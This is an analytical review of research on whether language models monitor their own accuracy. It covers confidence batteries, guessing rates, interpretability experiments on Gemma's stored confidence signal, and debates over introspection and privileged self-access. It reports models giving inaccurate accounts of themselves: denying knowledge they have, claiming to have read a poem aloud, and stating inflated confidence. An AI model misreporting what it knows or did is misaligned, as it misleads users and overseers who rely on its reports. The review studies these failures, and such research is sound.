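A model that withdraws 45% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones has a delta of +40 points. A model that withdraws both at the same rate has a delta of zero, whether it keeps every answer or withdraws every answer.

These probes are weaker than the monkey's choice in one respect. The battery scores the answers separately, so the model loses nothing by withdrawing a right answer. That makes KEEP and WITHDRAW closer to a yes-or-no confidence report than to a decision with consequences.

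The battery defines three profiles. "Blanket confidence" means keeping at least 95% of answers. Five models fit it, including four of Google's Gemini models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's average delta was −1.0. "Selective sensitivity" means a delta of at least +15, and eight models fit it, led by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at +39.4. "Blanket withdrawal" means keeping no more than 10% of answers, and only DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, fits it. R1 withdrew between 91% and 99% of its answers on each task, although its scored answers were all correct on four of the five tasks. The remaining six models fell between the profiles.

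The paper suggests that R1's long reasoning raises so many doubts that it withdraws its answers as a rule. But another reasoning model, Qwen 80B Think, kept nearly all of its answers, so reasoning alone can't be the cause. The paper also describes blanket confidence as consistent with monitoring without control, but it is just as consistent with no monitoring at all. On six deliberately misleading items about invented words, 17 of the 20 models got every item wrong, kept every answer and bet on all of them. Nothing in those choices suggests that the models had noticed a problem.

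The profiles also depend heavily on the cut-offs. Zhipu AI's GLM-5 missed the selective sensitivity profile by 0.4 points, and moving the cut-offs by five points would reclassify nine or ten of the 20 models. Each model did each item only once, so nobody knows how much the deltas would change on a second run.

For the most accurate models, a delta can depend on very few mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6's deltas ranged from +8.3 on learning invented words to +93.0 on a number-comparison task. It got 97.7% of that task's 88 items right, so it made only two mistakes. It must have withdrawn both, along with about six of its 86 right answers. Its average over the other four tasks is about +26, which is respectable but well below its five-task average of +39.4. Claude Opus 4.6 made no mistakes on the number task, so its delta there is undefined.

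In the sixth task, the model first chooses whether to answer directly for full credit if it is right, take a hint for half credit, or decline for a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered directly 98.6% of the time, and the paper classes it as a model that monitors its errors but doesn't regulate its behaviour in advance. This seems unfair because Sonnet earned 91% of the available credit, so a hint would have been worth taking only on the few questions where its chance of being right was below half. We can't learn much about whether a model knows when to be cautious from a task where it has so little to gain from caution.

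The paper also reports that the models' rankings for accuracy and for self-monitoring were "largely inverted". GLM-5 ranked first for accuracy and ninth for self-monitoring, while Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked thirteenth for accuracy and second for self-monitoring. But the paper's own correlation between accuracy and average delta is 0.16, which suggests almost no relationship. The paper also cites a signal-detection study by Cacioli, who wrote both papers, but the inverse ranking in that study disappeared when the marking was corrected. This doesn't affect the battery's own measurements, but the claim that two methods agree on an inversion no longer holds.

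### How often newer models guess

Newer models have since replaced most of those in the battery, and the current figures look very different for Google's. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, and revised its questions in October 2026. Its "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer:

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined)

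In late October the rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was also at 50%. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 59% in November even though only one model answered more questions correctly, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Knowing more facts evidently doesn't make a model more likely to admit when it doesn't know something.

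A low guessing rate doesn't by itself show good self-monitoring, because a model can get one by declining most questions at random. For example, a model that could answer 60 of 100 questions correctly but declines 90 at random would answer ten, getting six right and four wrong. Its guessing rate would be four wrong answers out of the 94 questions it didn't get right, or about 4%, which matches Gemini 4 Argon's rate.

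Argon's accuracy suggests that it does better than this. Its accuracy of 48% and its guessing rate together imply that, out of every 100 questions, it answered about 48 correctly and two incorrectly, and declined 50. About 96% of the answers it gave were therefore right. If it had declined at random, it would have needed to know about 96% of the answers on the whole test, which is hard to believe when other leading models get so many wrong. So Argon was probably declining selectively, but we can't tell how well. If it would have got only five of the 50 declined questions right, it monitors itself very well, but if it would have got 25 right, it is withholding many correct answers. Making it answer the questions it declined would help to show which is closer to the truth.

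Even a selective model loses some right answers by being cautious. Carbon guesses more than Argon but also gets ten more questions in every 100 right. Artificial Analysis gives each model an overall score, and the Gemini figures fit a score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. If that is how it works, Claude Opus 5.5's score of 48 implies about 65 right answers and 17 wrong ones per 100 questions, compared with 58 and five for Carbon. A clinic would probably prefer Carbon because it gives fewer wrong answers, but someone collecting leads to check later might reasonably prefer Opus for its extra right answers, regardless of how well either model knows its own abilities.

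The change in Google's models also suggests that guessing rates partly reflect policy. The older Gemini models in the battery almost never withdrew an answer, while Argon declines to answer half the questions it is given. The tests differ, so the comparison is loose. But developers can train a model to decline more often without improving its knowledge of its own limits.

A model can also deny knowing things that it knows. This matters in *backtesting*, which means trying out a trading strategy on past data, because the results are misleading if the model making the trades already knows what happened next. *LLMs Don’t Know What They Know* (2026) reports a test of GPT-5 for this kind of knowledge. The model got 76% of the facts right but claimed to know only 38%, and it could answer 61% of those it had said it didn't know. If these figures all cover the same facts, nearly everything it claimed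 to know was right, so only its denials were unreliable. Such denials would just be too modest in a chatbot, but relying on them in a backtest could make a strategy look far better than it is.

### Misjudging general ability

Current models seem bad at judging how capable they are overall, which is a different skill from knowing which of their answers are unreliable. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked recent Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, without the background instructions a chat service normally supplies. They identified the right family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their version or whether they were one of the family's larger or smaller models. A chatbot that names its version correctly may be reading it from those instructions.

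Recent models also underestimated their own abilities. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their scores on the Epoch Capability Index, a combined measure of general ability. But on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, Fable 5.2 ranks first with a score above 60, while Haiku 5.5 scores 36.

Variengien then let models use the web and coding tools freely to test themselves. The models barely changed their estimates. Most of the changes came from working out when their training data ended and inferring that they had been released after that date, rather than from observing their own performance.

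Variengien acknowledges that these are quick experiments. A tentative explanation for the results is that models' beliefs about themselves may come more from what their training text says about earlier AI systems than from their own behaviour, even after training on millions of attempts at hard tasks. Those earlier systems were usually weaker, which would explain why the models tend to underestimate their abilities.

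## How does a model produce a confidence report?

A model's choices can suggest that it tracks its own performance, but they don't show how. When a model's weights are public, researchers can read its hidden states, change them, and measure the effect on its stated confidence. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this with Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers, in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026).

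A model might work out its confidence only when asked, by looking back over the question and the answer (just-in-time computation). Or it might evaluate the answer as soon as the answer is complete, store the result and look it up if somebody asks (cached retrieval). The confidence itself could be a readout of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, or a further evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

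The prompt showed Gemma a trivia question and the answer it had given earlier, followed by a line break. It then asked for a confidence rating on a scale of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and ended with a colon, after which Gemma produced its rating. The hidden states at the line break can't reflect the request for a rating, because a token can draw only on the tokens before it. If those hidden states contain a confidence signal, Gemma must have computed it without being asked.

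### Interfering with the signal

Kumaran and colleagues averaged Gemma's hidden states over the 25 answers with the highest confidence ratings and the 25 with the lowest, then subtracted one average from the other. All 50 answers were correct, so the difference reflected confidence rather than accuracy. They then steered the model by adding this difference to the hidden state at a single token and layer, or subtracting it. Steering at the line break markedly raised or lowered the ratings, most of all at layers 21 to 25, which should not happen if Gemma computes its confidence only when asked. Steering at the final colon also changed the ratings, but its effect peaked at layers 30 to 35, as expected if the signal moves from the line break to the colon. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

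In the second experiment, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other trials, which removed the information about what Gemma had answered. On answers it had previously rated highly, its confidence fell to the lowest rating. They then restored the original hidden state at one token and one layer, a method called patching. Cached retrieval predicts that restoring the line break will recover at least some of the confidence. At layer 25 it recovered 24%, whereas restoring the next token recovered none. Restoring the colon at late layers recovered nearly all of it, which is unsurprising because the model converts the colon's final state directly into the rating.

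The third experiment tested whether Gemma's confidence ratings depend on the line break. The team replaced the hidden state at the line break with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials, which removes anything specific to the current question. If Gemma computes its confidence from scratch at the colon, this ablation should not change the ratings. The ablation partly disrupted them, with the largest effect at layer 25, while ablating the next token again had no effect.

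These results didn't rule out the possibility that the line break stores only a summary of the answer, which Gemma uses to work out its confidence later. To test this, the team replaced the line break's hidden state in one trial with the state from another trial matched for length. If the state held only a summary, the swap should cause the same disruption whatever the confidence in the donor trial. Instead, states from low-confidence trials lowered the ratings of high-confidence answers, and states from high-confidence trials raised the ratings of low-confidence answers. Swaps between trials of similar confidence didn't produce these shifts. So the state carries something tied to confidence, but the swaps alone can't show whether it is a judgement about the answer or something else, such as a marker that the question is obscure.

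Finally, Kumaran and colleagues traced the information's route by blocking particular tokens from drawing on others, using a shorter prompt that asked for a single digit. If the model computed its confidence just in time, the colon would need to draw on the question and answer. Blocking its access to both the question and the answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than a control block did. Blocking the colon's access to the line break changed about 21%, with a peak at layers 30 to 36. Blocking the line break's access to the answer changed about 20%, at layers 22 to 28. Information therefore passes from the answer to the line break and, several layers later, to the colon.

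Together these experiments are good evidence for cached retrieval, but other routes clearly matter too. Cutting the link between the line break and the colon left about four in five ratings unchanged. With the longer prompt, cutting that link had no effect, probably because the information could reach the colon through the hundred or more tokens of instructions in between. When the team stopped every later token from drawing on the last token of the answer, half the ratings changed. When they let only the line break draw on it, only 20% changed. Kumaran and colleagues therefore call cached retrieval the dominant route rather than the only one.

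These experiments also don't directly show that Gemma computes its confidence while answering. Gemma wrote its answers under one prompt and read them back in another, and the team interfered only with the reading. A model processes its own words and pasted words in the same way, so Gemma probably forms a similar signal right after writing an answer, but this is an inference.

The pattern also appeared with mathematics and general-knowledge questions and in a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B. It mostly held in Magistral Small, which writes out its reasoning before answering. In that model, ablating the line break made no difference, apparently because the reasoning text carried the same information. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that suppressing particular phrases in a model's reasoning changed its confidence, so the wording of that text may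 matter too.

### More than token probabilities

To find out what the stored signal contains, Kumaran and colleagues tried to predict Gemma's ratings from six summaries of the answer's log-probabilities, such as their average and the value for the least likely token. Together these explained 10% of the variance in the ratings, and adding the hidden state at the line break explained another 38%. The team also steered, patched and ablated the token just before the answer, whose state produces the answer's first token, but this did not affect the ratings.

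So Gemma's stated confidence is not simply a readout of its token probabilities. Output probabilities could still explain some of the unexplained 90%, because the six summaries cover only the tokens Gemma produced, not how the remaining probability was divided among the alternatives. But the null results at the token before the answer make it unlikely that output probabilities account for most of it.

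Log-probability separated Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones slightly better than its stated confidence did (type-2 area 0.75 versus 0.71), so a more elaborate signal isn't necessarily more accurate. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, found similar values of 0.76 and 0.74. Stated confidence was better calibrated in that study, with an expected calibration error of 0.13 versus 0.20. A clinic that wants to find errors and has access to token probabilities would therefore gain little by asking Gemma how sure it was instead.

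### Catching an error after making it

The source of a system's confidence affects whether the system can catch its own mistakes. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) explains why using a simple model based on signal detection theory. In the model, a person judges whether a pattern is moving left (d = −1) or right (d = 1). The evidence X follows a bell curve centred on d with a standard deviation of 1, and the person answers "right" if X is above zero.

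On a first-order account, the same evidence determines both the answer and the confidence in it. If both directions are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−2|X|))

With X = 0.2, the person answers "right" with 60% confidence. However weak the evidence, confidence can't fall below 50%, because evidence that favoured "left" would have led the person to answer "left". The person therefore can't conclude that their answer was probably wrong.

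Suppose that a second piece of evidence, −1.2, arrives after the answer. The total is now −1.0, and confidence in "right" falls to 12%, so the person can tell that the answer was probably a mistake. Fleming and Daw call this a postdecisional model. In their second-order model, confidence is based on separate evidence that is only partly correlated with the evidence behind the answer. The person also treats the answer itself as a clue to that other evidence, much as one might judge a colleague's decision. If the two sets of evidence are identical, the model reduces to the first-order one and the person can no longer detect errors.

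Similarly, when a language model always picks the most probable token, its log-probabilities favour whatever it picked. But the 50% floor doesn't apply to open questions. If a model's best guess at an obscure date has a probability of 20%, that already indicates the guess is probably wrong. But the model's probabilities can't rank a different date above the one chosen. A later evaluation can, because it draws on the finished answer. Kumaran and colleagues compare this to the difference between recall and recognition, since someone who can't remember a name may still recognise that a suggested name is wrong.

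In the follow-up, Gemma answered 7,227 trivia questions. It then saw each answer again, replied Y or N to whether it was correct, and gave a second answer. Among Gemma's wrong answers, log-probability barely predicted which ones it would reject. Stated confidence predicted this moderately well, with an area under the curve of about 0.7. A probe, a small classifier trained on the hidden state at the line break, reached 0.96, even though the line break again came before the request for a verdict.

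The 0.96 measures how well the probe predicts Gemma's verdict, not whether that verdict is right. Across all the answers, the probe's score correlated at 0.91 with how strongly Gemma favoured Y over N, but at only 0.46 with whether the answer was correct.

Gemma's verdicts were lenient. It approved 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. An N was still informative, since more than four in five of the answers it rejected were wrong. A Y added little information, raising the chance that an answer was right from 76% to about 81%. If the clinic's nurse read only the answers such a model rejected, she would miss about two thirds of its mistakes.

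The team also tested whether the signal merely marks hard questions. They asked Gemma each question 20 times to estimate how reliably it could retrieve the right answer. Even after they allowed for this reliability, the state at the line break helped predict whether Gemma would change its answer.

The evaluation also worked on answers Gemma hadn't written. Gemma accepted 31% of plausible wrong answers invented by another model and 59% of its own wrong answers to the same questions. Gemma may be biased towards its own answers, but its mistakes are also the wrong answers it is most likely to rate as plausible. Since the same process can evaluate another model's answer, it need not rely on information available only to the model that wrote the answer.

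The line break can support error detection but isn't essential to it. After the team scrambled the answer, patching the original line-break activations back in at layer 30 recovered 74% of Gemma's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Ablating the line break alone didn't reduce that ability. At some layers, though, ablating both the line break and the last token of the answer reduced it more than ablating the last token alone, so the two tokens seem to carry some of the same information.

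Gemma's second answers were right 79% of the time, up from 76% for its first answers. Some of this gain may come from the prompts, because the first prompt forbade reasoning and the second answers often contained it. When Gemma changed a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time, and its stated confidence did not predict which changes would succeed. The hidden state at the line break predicted this weakly, with an area under the curve of 0.61. The area was 0.68 for Qwen, and 0.86 when Gemma judged how pairs of sentences were related. But a probe trained on trivia worked poorly on the sentence task, and vice versa, so an operator would probably have to train a new probe for each kind of work.

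Kumaran and colleagues conclude that language models have a second-order confidence architecture. Their results count against the simplest first-order account, but error detection alone can't establish a second-order architecture, because Fleming and Daw's postdecisional model can detect errors too. Kumaran and colleagues also use "second-order" in a weaker sense than Singh and colleagues, who require a model to represent one of its own states as such. A model that judges Lyon to be a poor answer to a question about the capital of France may be representing only Lyon and France.

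### Why stated confidence is often too high

Small chat models often state very high confidence whether or not they are right. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with three to nine billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when a prompt simply asks for a percentage.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the components responsible in two models of about three billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. Just before the model wrote its rating, the team measured how strongly it favoured high numbers over low ones:

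confidence preference = average score of six high ratings − average score of six low ratings

The high ratings ran from 70 to 99 and the low ones from 0 to 30. The team then replaced the model's wrong answers with the correct ones and selected the cases where this made the model much less confident. They compared the two versions of each case to estimate how much each connection inside the model contributed to the inflated confidence.

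Fewer than 0.6% of the connections were enough to reproduce most of the effect, and removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of it. The most important components were in the middle and late layers and were largely the same for different sets of questions.

Changing only ten components made the models much better calibrated. On one set of factual questions, replacing these components' outputs with averages cut Llama's expected calibration error from 0.570 to 0.018. Subtracting only part of the overconfidence signal left a larger calibration error of 0.063 but gave a better Brier score (0.146 compared with 0.161). Neither change altered the answers, so the version with the lower calibration error must have been worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, which made it more like the invented Model A.

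The components responded to whether the answer was the model's own, and hardly at all to whether it was correct. In one example, the model was asked for Henry Feilden's occupation and answered "architect". When the team replaced answers like this with the correct one ("politician"), the model's preference for high ratings fell by an average of 8.5 points. It fell by 7.7 points with another wrong answer of the same kind ("priest") and by 8.7 with something unrelated ("board game").

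Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model "is confident in what it said, not in what is true", but they had selected cases in which the model was less confident in the truth than in its own mistake. So their conclusion doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that Gemma evaluates how well an answer fits the question. A model that does this, but has wrongly learned that Feilden was an architect, should reject both "politician" and "priest". Where the correct answer raised the model's confidence, the team found an entirely different set of leading components. The experiment explains how a mistaken belief can become a confident report, but it doesn't show that stated confidence ignores correctness in general.

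A model can also have a good internal estimate of its accuracy and fail to report it. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B questions without mentioning confidence. They found a direction in its hidden states that correlated at 0.80 with how often it got each question right over repeated attempts. The direction that best predicted its stated confidence was almost perpendicular to this one. The angle alone is weak evidence that the internal estimate and the stated confidence are unconnected, because hidden states have thousands of dimensions and nearly perpendicular directions can still carry related information.

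Miao and Ungar's interventions are more persuasive. Steering Llama-3.1-8B raised its average stated confidence on the same kind of mathematics questions from 18% to 86%, although the questions were no easier. When they read a model's internal estimate of its accuracy and steered its stated confidence to match, calibration improved by a factor of four to seven.

An operator who can read the hidden states could use this method to recover a good estimate that the model fails to report. The method wouldn't help if the stored evaluation were wrong, which seems to be what happened when Gemma approved 68% of its wrong trivia answers. The signal at the line break predicted Gemma's verdicts almost perfectly, so the error was probably in the stored evaluation rather than in how Gemma reported it.

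## What would show that a model observes itself rather than its input?

Gemma's confidence rating may only reflect how well an answer fits a question, which anyone could judge by reading both. To count the rating as self-observation, we need a test that someone who had only read the text would fail, and researchers disagree about how strict that test should be.

### Two requirements

Singh and colleagues set the strictest test, which requires both privileged access and second-order computation. A model without privileged access is only predicting from the text what a model like itself would do.

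Accuracy in reporting tampering doesn't establish second-order computation. If tampering usually makes hidden states larger, a rule that reports tampering whenever a hidden state is large enough could be just as accurate as a model that really monitored its own states. To tell the two apart, researchers would need cases where hidden states are large without tampering, and cases where tampering leaves their size unchanged. The rule would raise a false alarm in the first and miss the tampering in the second.

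Singh and colleagues follow the philosopher William Ramsey, who argues that calling something a representation should explain more than calling it a reliable cause does. A strip of two metals bends as the temperature changes, but saying that it represents temperature adds little unless some system uses it as a stand-in for temperature. Similarly, if a state means "my processing is abnormal", other parts of the model should use it, for instance to hedge an answer. The state should also respond to many kinds of abnormality, not just large hidden states.

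Even this would not be conclusive, because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. Singh and colleagues admit they have no direct test for second-order computation. Most of the experimental dispute is about privileged access, because researchers can test for it.

### Less demanding definitions

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose a much weaker criterion. They call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped to cause the report.

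Models sometimes report doing things they had no means of doing. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process, the model claimed to have read the poem aloud several times. It was most likely imitating how human writers describe their work.

In their other example, Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature (how randomly it picks tokens) was high or low. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "low". At a high temperature, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high". The temperature affected the style of the sentence, and the model inferred the temperature from the style. Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection, but they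 don't claim the model is always right.

Their definition fits theories on which people also know themselves indirectly. For example, a woman might realise she is nervous by noticing that she keeps checking the door, much as she would infer it about a friend. If that is how human self-knowledge works, requiring privileged access may demand something of models that people lack. Singh and colleagues reply that they are challenging the claim that models have a dedicated capacity to inspect their hidden states, which a phrase like "introspective awareness" suggests, and not the claim that models can know themselves by inference.

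Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that the causal definition counts too much as introspection. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He reads it and correctly says that he has a fever. His temperature caused his report, but he has not introspected, since anyone in the room could have read the thermometer.

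One proposed definition says that introspection must give a system more reliable information about its internal states than an outsider could get with the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation matters because an outsider with full access to a model and unlimited computing power could work out anything about it. This definition suits the clinic, because the assistant's own confidence would have no special value if a second model could spot mistakes in its answers just as well with the same amount of computation.

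Song and colleagues then repeated the temperature test with four models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked for a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real temperature was. So the models were judging the style of the sentence, which the prompt could change without changing the temperature.

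The team also compared each model's judgement of its own temperature with other models' judgements of the same sentences. The models did no better on themselves, but none did better than guessing. This limits the comparison, because any special access a model has to itself can't show up as higher accuracy when the task is too hard for every model. Temperature is also unusually hard to detect. It is applied after the network has computed its scores, so it isn't stored in the hidden states that produce the sentence, and a model can only infer it from the tokens that came out.

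### Is there anyone to do the introspecting?

Introspection seems to need one entity that both has a state and reports it, so we can doubt that a model introspects even if its reports are accurate. A person's brain changes throughout a conversation, whereas a chatbot's weights stay the same and the model works out each reply from the transcript. If we gave the transcript to a different model, it would carry on as if it had written the earlier replies. If it then said "I was unsure about my last answer", it would be hard to say whose uncertainty it was describing. Comșa and Shanahan raise this objection against their own approach.

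They give a functionalist definition of introspection, based on what a process does rather than what kind of being carries it out. They ask that the state and the report of it occur within a single reply, which they treat as the work of one entity. They also point out that human memory makes mistakes and can be influenced by social pressure. They cite the philosophers Kammerer and Frankish, who define introspection as a system representing its own current states in a way that lets it use the information to guide its behaviour. Neither definition mentions a subject that persists over time.

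This answer works well for a confidence rating that a model gives straight after its answer, because the hidden states that produced the answer are still available. It works less well when the rating comes in a later reply. Suppose a patient asks the clinic's assistant "how sure were you?" and the service sends that message to a different model. The reply may sound like a memory, but the second model is assessing an answer it didn't produce.

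### Predicting labels made from hidden states

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, looked for evidence that models can read their hidden states directly. They adapted neurofeedback, in which people see a live readout of their own brain activity and learn to change it. A model processed short first-person descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. For each sentence, the team averaged the hidden states at one layer into a single list of numbers, h, and measured how far it pointed along a chosen direction, w:

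label = 1 if w · h > θ, and 0 otherwise

The researchers set the threshold θ at the median, so about half the sentences got each label. They then showed the model a series of labelled sentences, told it that the labels scored "the activation of your brain", and asked it to label a new one.

One direction best separated acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. The others were principal components, the directions along which the hidden states vary, ranked from most variation to least. Llama 3.1 8B improved as it saw more examples. It did best on the moral direction, and better on the early components than the later ones. It always did much worse than a simple classifier with direct access to the hidden states. Li and colleagues concluded that models can monitor only a small part of their internal activity, which they call a "metacognitive space".

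But a model might do all this without monitoring itself. The sentences included "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" and the same sentence with "hated" instead of "loved". A reader who saw enough pairs like this, in which the two sentences had different labels, would guess that the labels had to do with morality.

Singh and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. In the first, they shuffled the moral labels and then looked for the direction that best separated them. The resulting direction had no moral meaning, but it still labeled every sentence based on the model's hidden states, so a model that could read those states could in principle have learned to predict the labels. Accuracy instead fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label.

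For the principal components, classifiers trained on the input alone predicted the labels at least as well as the language model did when given as many examples. These classifiers used only the lists of numbers that represent the tokens before the first layer processes them. The results were similar for the larger Llama 3.1 70B.

The shuffled labels don't prove that models lack access to their hidden states. Li and colleagues never claimed that a model can read every direction, and an arbitrary one may lie outside the part it can read. But the model succeeded only on directions it could infer from the text, and those successes can't show that it was reading anything other than the text.

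### A subtler property

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) studied how strongly a model encodes true and false answers while it reasons, a property that is harder to guess from a sentence. They asked Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B factual questions together with false claims, for example that, according to Encyclopedia Britannica, the capital of France is New York.

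To measure this, they took hidden states from the model's reasoning and pasted each one into a separate run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then wrote about Paris, they counted the hidden state as encoding Paris. The "belief dominance" of an answer b is the share of hidden states that encode it:

BD(b) = (1 / (n × L)) Σ_i Σ_l ψ(h_i,l , b)

Here n is the number of tokens, L is the number of layers, and ψ is 1 if the hidden state for token i at layer l encodes b and 0 otherwise. The team sorted the results into low, middle and high, then gave the model 30 labelled examples and asked it to label other questions. Its accuracy was between 42% and 54%, compared with 33% for guessing.

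Singh and colleagues again trained classifiers that saw only a small part of the input, two names from each question, such as "France" and "New York". The classifiers didn't see the supposed source of the claim, or even that there was a false claim. They still did slightly better than the models in every comparison.

| Answer whose dominance is predicted | Model itself | Classifier given the subject and the false answer | Classifier given the true and false answers |
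|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, true answer | 46% | 50% | 49% |
| Llama, false answer | 54% | 55% | 57% |
| Gemma, true answer | 48% | 57% | 55% |
| Gemma, false answer | 42% | 50% | 48% |

Singh and colleagues suspect that the labels partly reflect how common the names are, since models recall facts about well-known things more reliably. However, the comparison was not quite fair, because the classifiers learned from about 450 questions and the models from only 30. The results show that the names contain enough information to predict the labels this well, but they don't show that a model could have found the pattern from so few examples.

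Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues partly address the concern that a model could predict its labels using only general facts about the questions, such as how famous the names were. They had each of two models predict labels derived from its own hidden states and labels derived from the other model's. The test used 356 cases, out of 1,000, where the two models' belief scores clearly differed. Both models did better on their own labels, an advantage they should not have had if they relied only on those facts.

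This is the best evidence for privileged access in either of these studies, but the choice of cases weakens it. In all 356, Gemma leaned strongly towards one answer and Llama did not. A model could therefore gain an advantage by tending to give its own typical label, without knowing anything about the particular question. Testing input-only classifiers on the same 356 cases would help show how much of the advantage remains. Even a real advantage might not require a model to represent its own belief. Recognising a name, for example, could affect both its belief score and its guess at the label.

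The team also kept the text fixed and injected a hidden state that encoded the false answer. Gemma then gave the false answer a "high" label in 47% of cases, up from 17%. The injection moved the average label by 0.52 on the three-point scale, compared with 0.09 when the team injected an unrelated name. So the labels depend on the hidden states' contents. But the injection made the false answer more prominent inside the model, much as repeating it in the question might, and ordinary processing could turn that into a higher label. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues acknowledge this and say that only a study of the mechanism could establish second-order monitoring.

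### Changing a hidden state on request

Li and colleagues also asked models to change their hidden states by imitating sentences with one label or the other. The models succeeded to some extent, especially when they could write the sentence themselves. But a model that has worked out that one label goes with kindness can succeed just by writing something kind. Fixing the sentence in advance doesn't fully solve this problem, because the hidden states may still reflect the kind sentence the model was about to write.

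For *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) told a model to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and to maximise a score from 0 to 100, without telling it what the score measured. A classifier computed the score from the model's hidden states, for example from how positive they were. In some sessions positive states earned high scores, and in others negative states did. A model that could control its hidden states should have moved them in opposite directions in the two kinds of session.

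Of 120 tests on four models, 45 showed a statistically significant difference in the right direction, far more than chance would produce. But all the effects were small, and more than half of the 45 were tests of sentiment. In the sentiment sessions shown in the paper, the hidden states became more positive over time even when the scores were random.

Some of the significant results may not reflect control either. If a model's hidden states drift towards the positive anyway, its scores rise in sessions that reward positive states and fall in sessions that reward negative ones. The model reads these scores, and reading good ones could itself make its hidden states more positive. The results could also understate control, because the classifiers were only 73% accurate on average and so gave poor feedback to any model that did have some control.

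### Predicting one's own behaviour

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) compared what a model knows about itself with what another model can learn about it. They asked the model questions such as "what would be the second character of your output?" about prompts it had not yet answered, then ran those prompts to check its predictions. The model could not write out any reasoning before answering.

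Without training to predict their own behaviour, models did about as well as they would have by always giving the most common answer. The team then trained each model on thousands of examples of its own behaviour, which raised GPT-4o's average accuracy on new kinds of prompt from 33% to 49%. To test whether the gain came from self-knowledge, they also trained GPT-4o, the more capable model, on the same number of examples of Llama 3.1 70B's behaviour. Llama still predicted its own behaviour more accurately than GPT-4o did, by 17 percentage points.

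In another experiment, Binder and colleagues further trained a model to change its behaviour, without including any examples of it predicting that behaviour. Its predictions shifted to match its new behaviour, which makes it less likely that the model had only memorised a description of itself. However, the method failed on harder tasks, such as predicting features of a story the model would write.

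Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may succeed by self-simulation, working out internally what it would answer and then reading off the second character. This would give Llama privileged access relative to GPT-4o, which can't run Llama's computation. But as Singh and colleagues point out, self-simulation requires nothing second-order. The model would answer the question as usual and then process the answer, without representing the answer as its own.

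*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) also questions the comparison itself, noting that the models needed special training before they showed strong signs of introspection and that Binder and colleagues did not control for how similar the two models were. GPT-4o may predict Llama badly because the two are built and trained differently. A near-copy of Llama might predict Llama almost as well as Llama predicts itself, and we would not normally say that one person can introspect on another's mind because they think alike.

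Under Song and colleagues' definition, whether self-prediction counts as introspection depends on what the outsider is allowed to do. Anyone who can run Llama could give it the prompt and look at the second character of its answer. That would be more reliable than asking Llama to predict the character, and would take about as much compute. Song and colleagues nevertheless cite Binder's result as evidence of privileged self-access, which suggests they have a more restricted outsider in mind.

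### Reporting planted preferences

According to Singh and colleagues, the most carefully controlled positive result comes from Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025). Plunkett's team trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary people, each with different tastes in something such as condos or refrigerators. Every option had five numerical attributes, and each person had five random weights between −100 and 100 that set how much each attribute counted for or against an option. The training examples contained only the choices, not the weights.

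The models learned the preferences well. The weights that best explained their later choices correlated at 0.84 and 0.87 with the planted weights. The team then asked the models, in separate conversations, how heavily they weighted each attribute. These reports correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that drove the choices. Further training on accurate self-reports raised the correlations to about 0.75 for preferences that this training had not covered. For preferences that nobody had planted, it raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 in one model and from 0.40 to 0.70 in the other.

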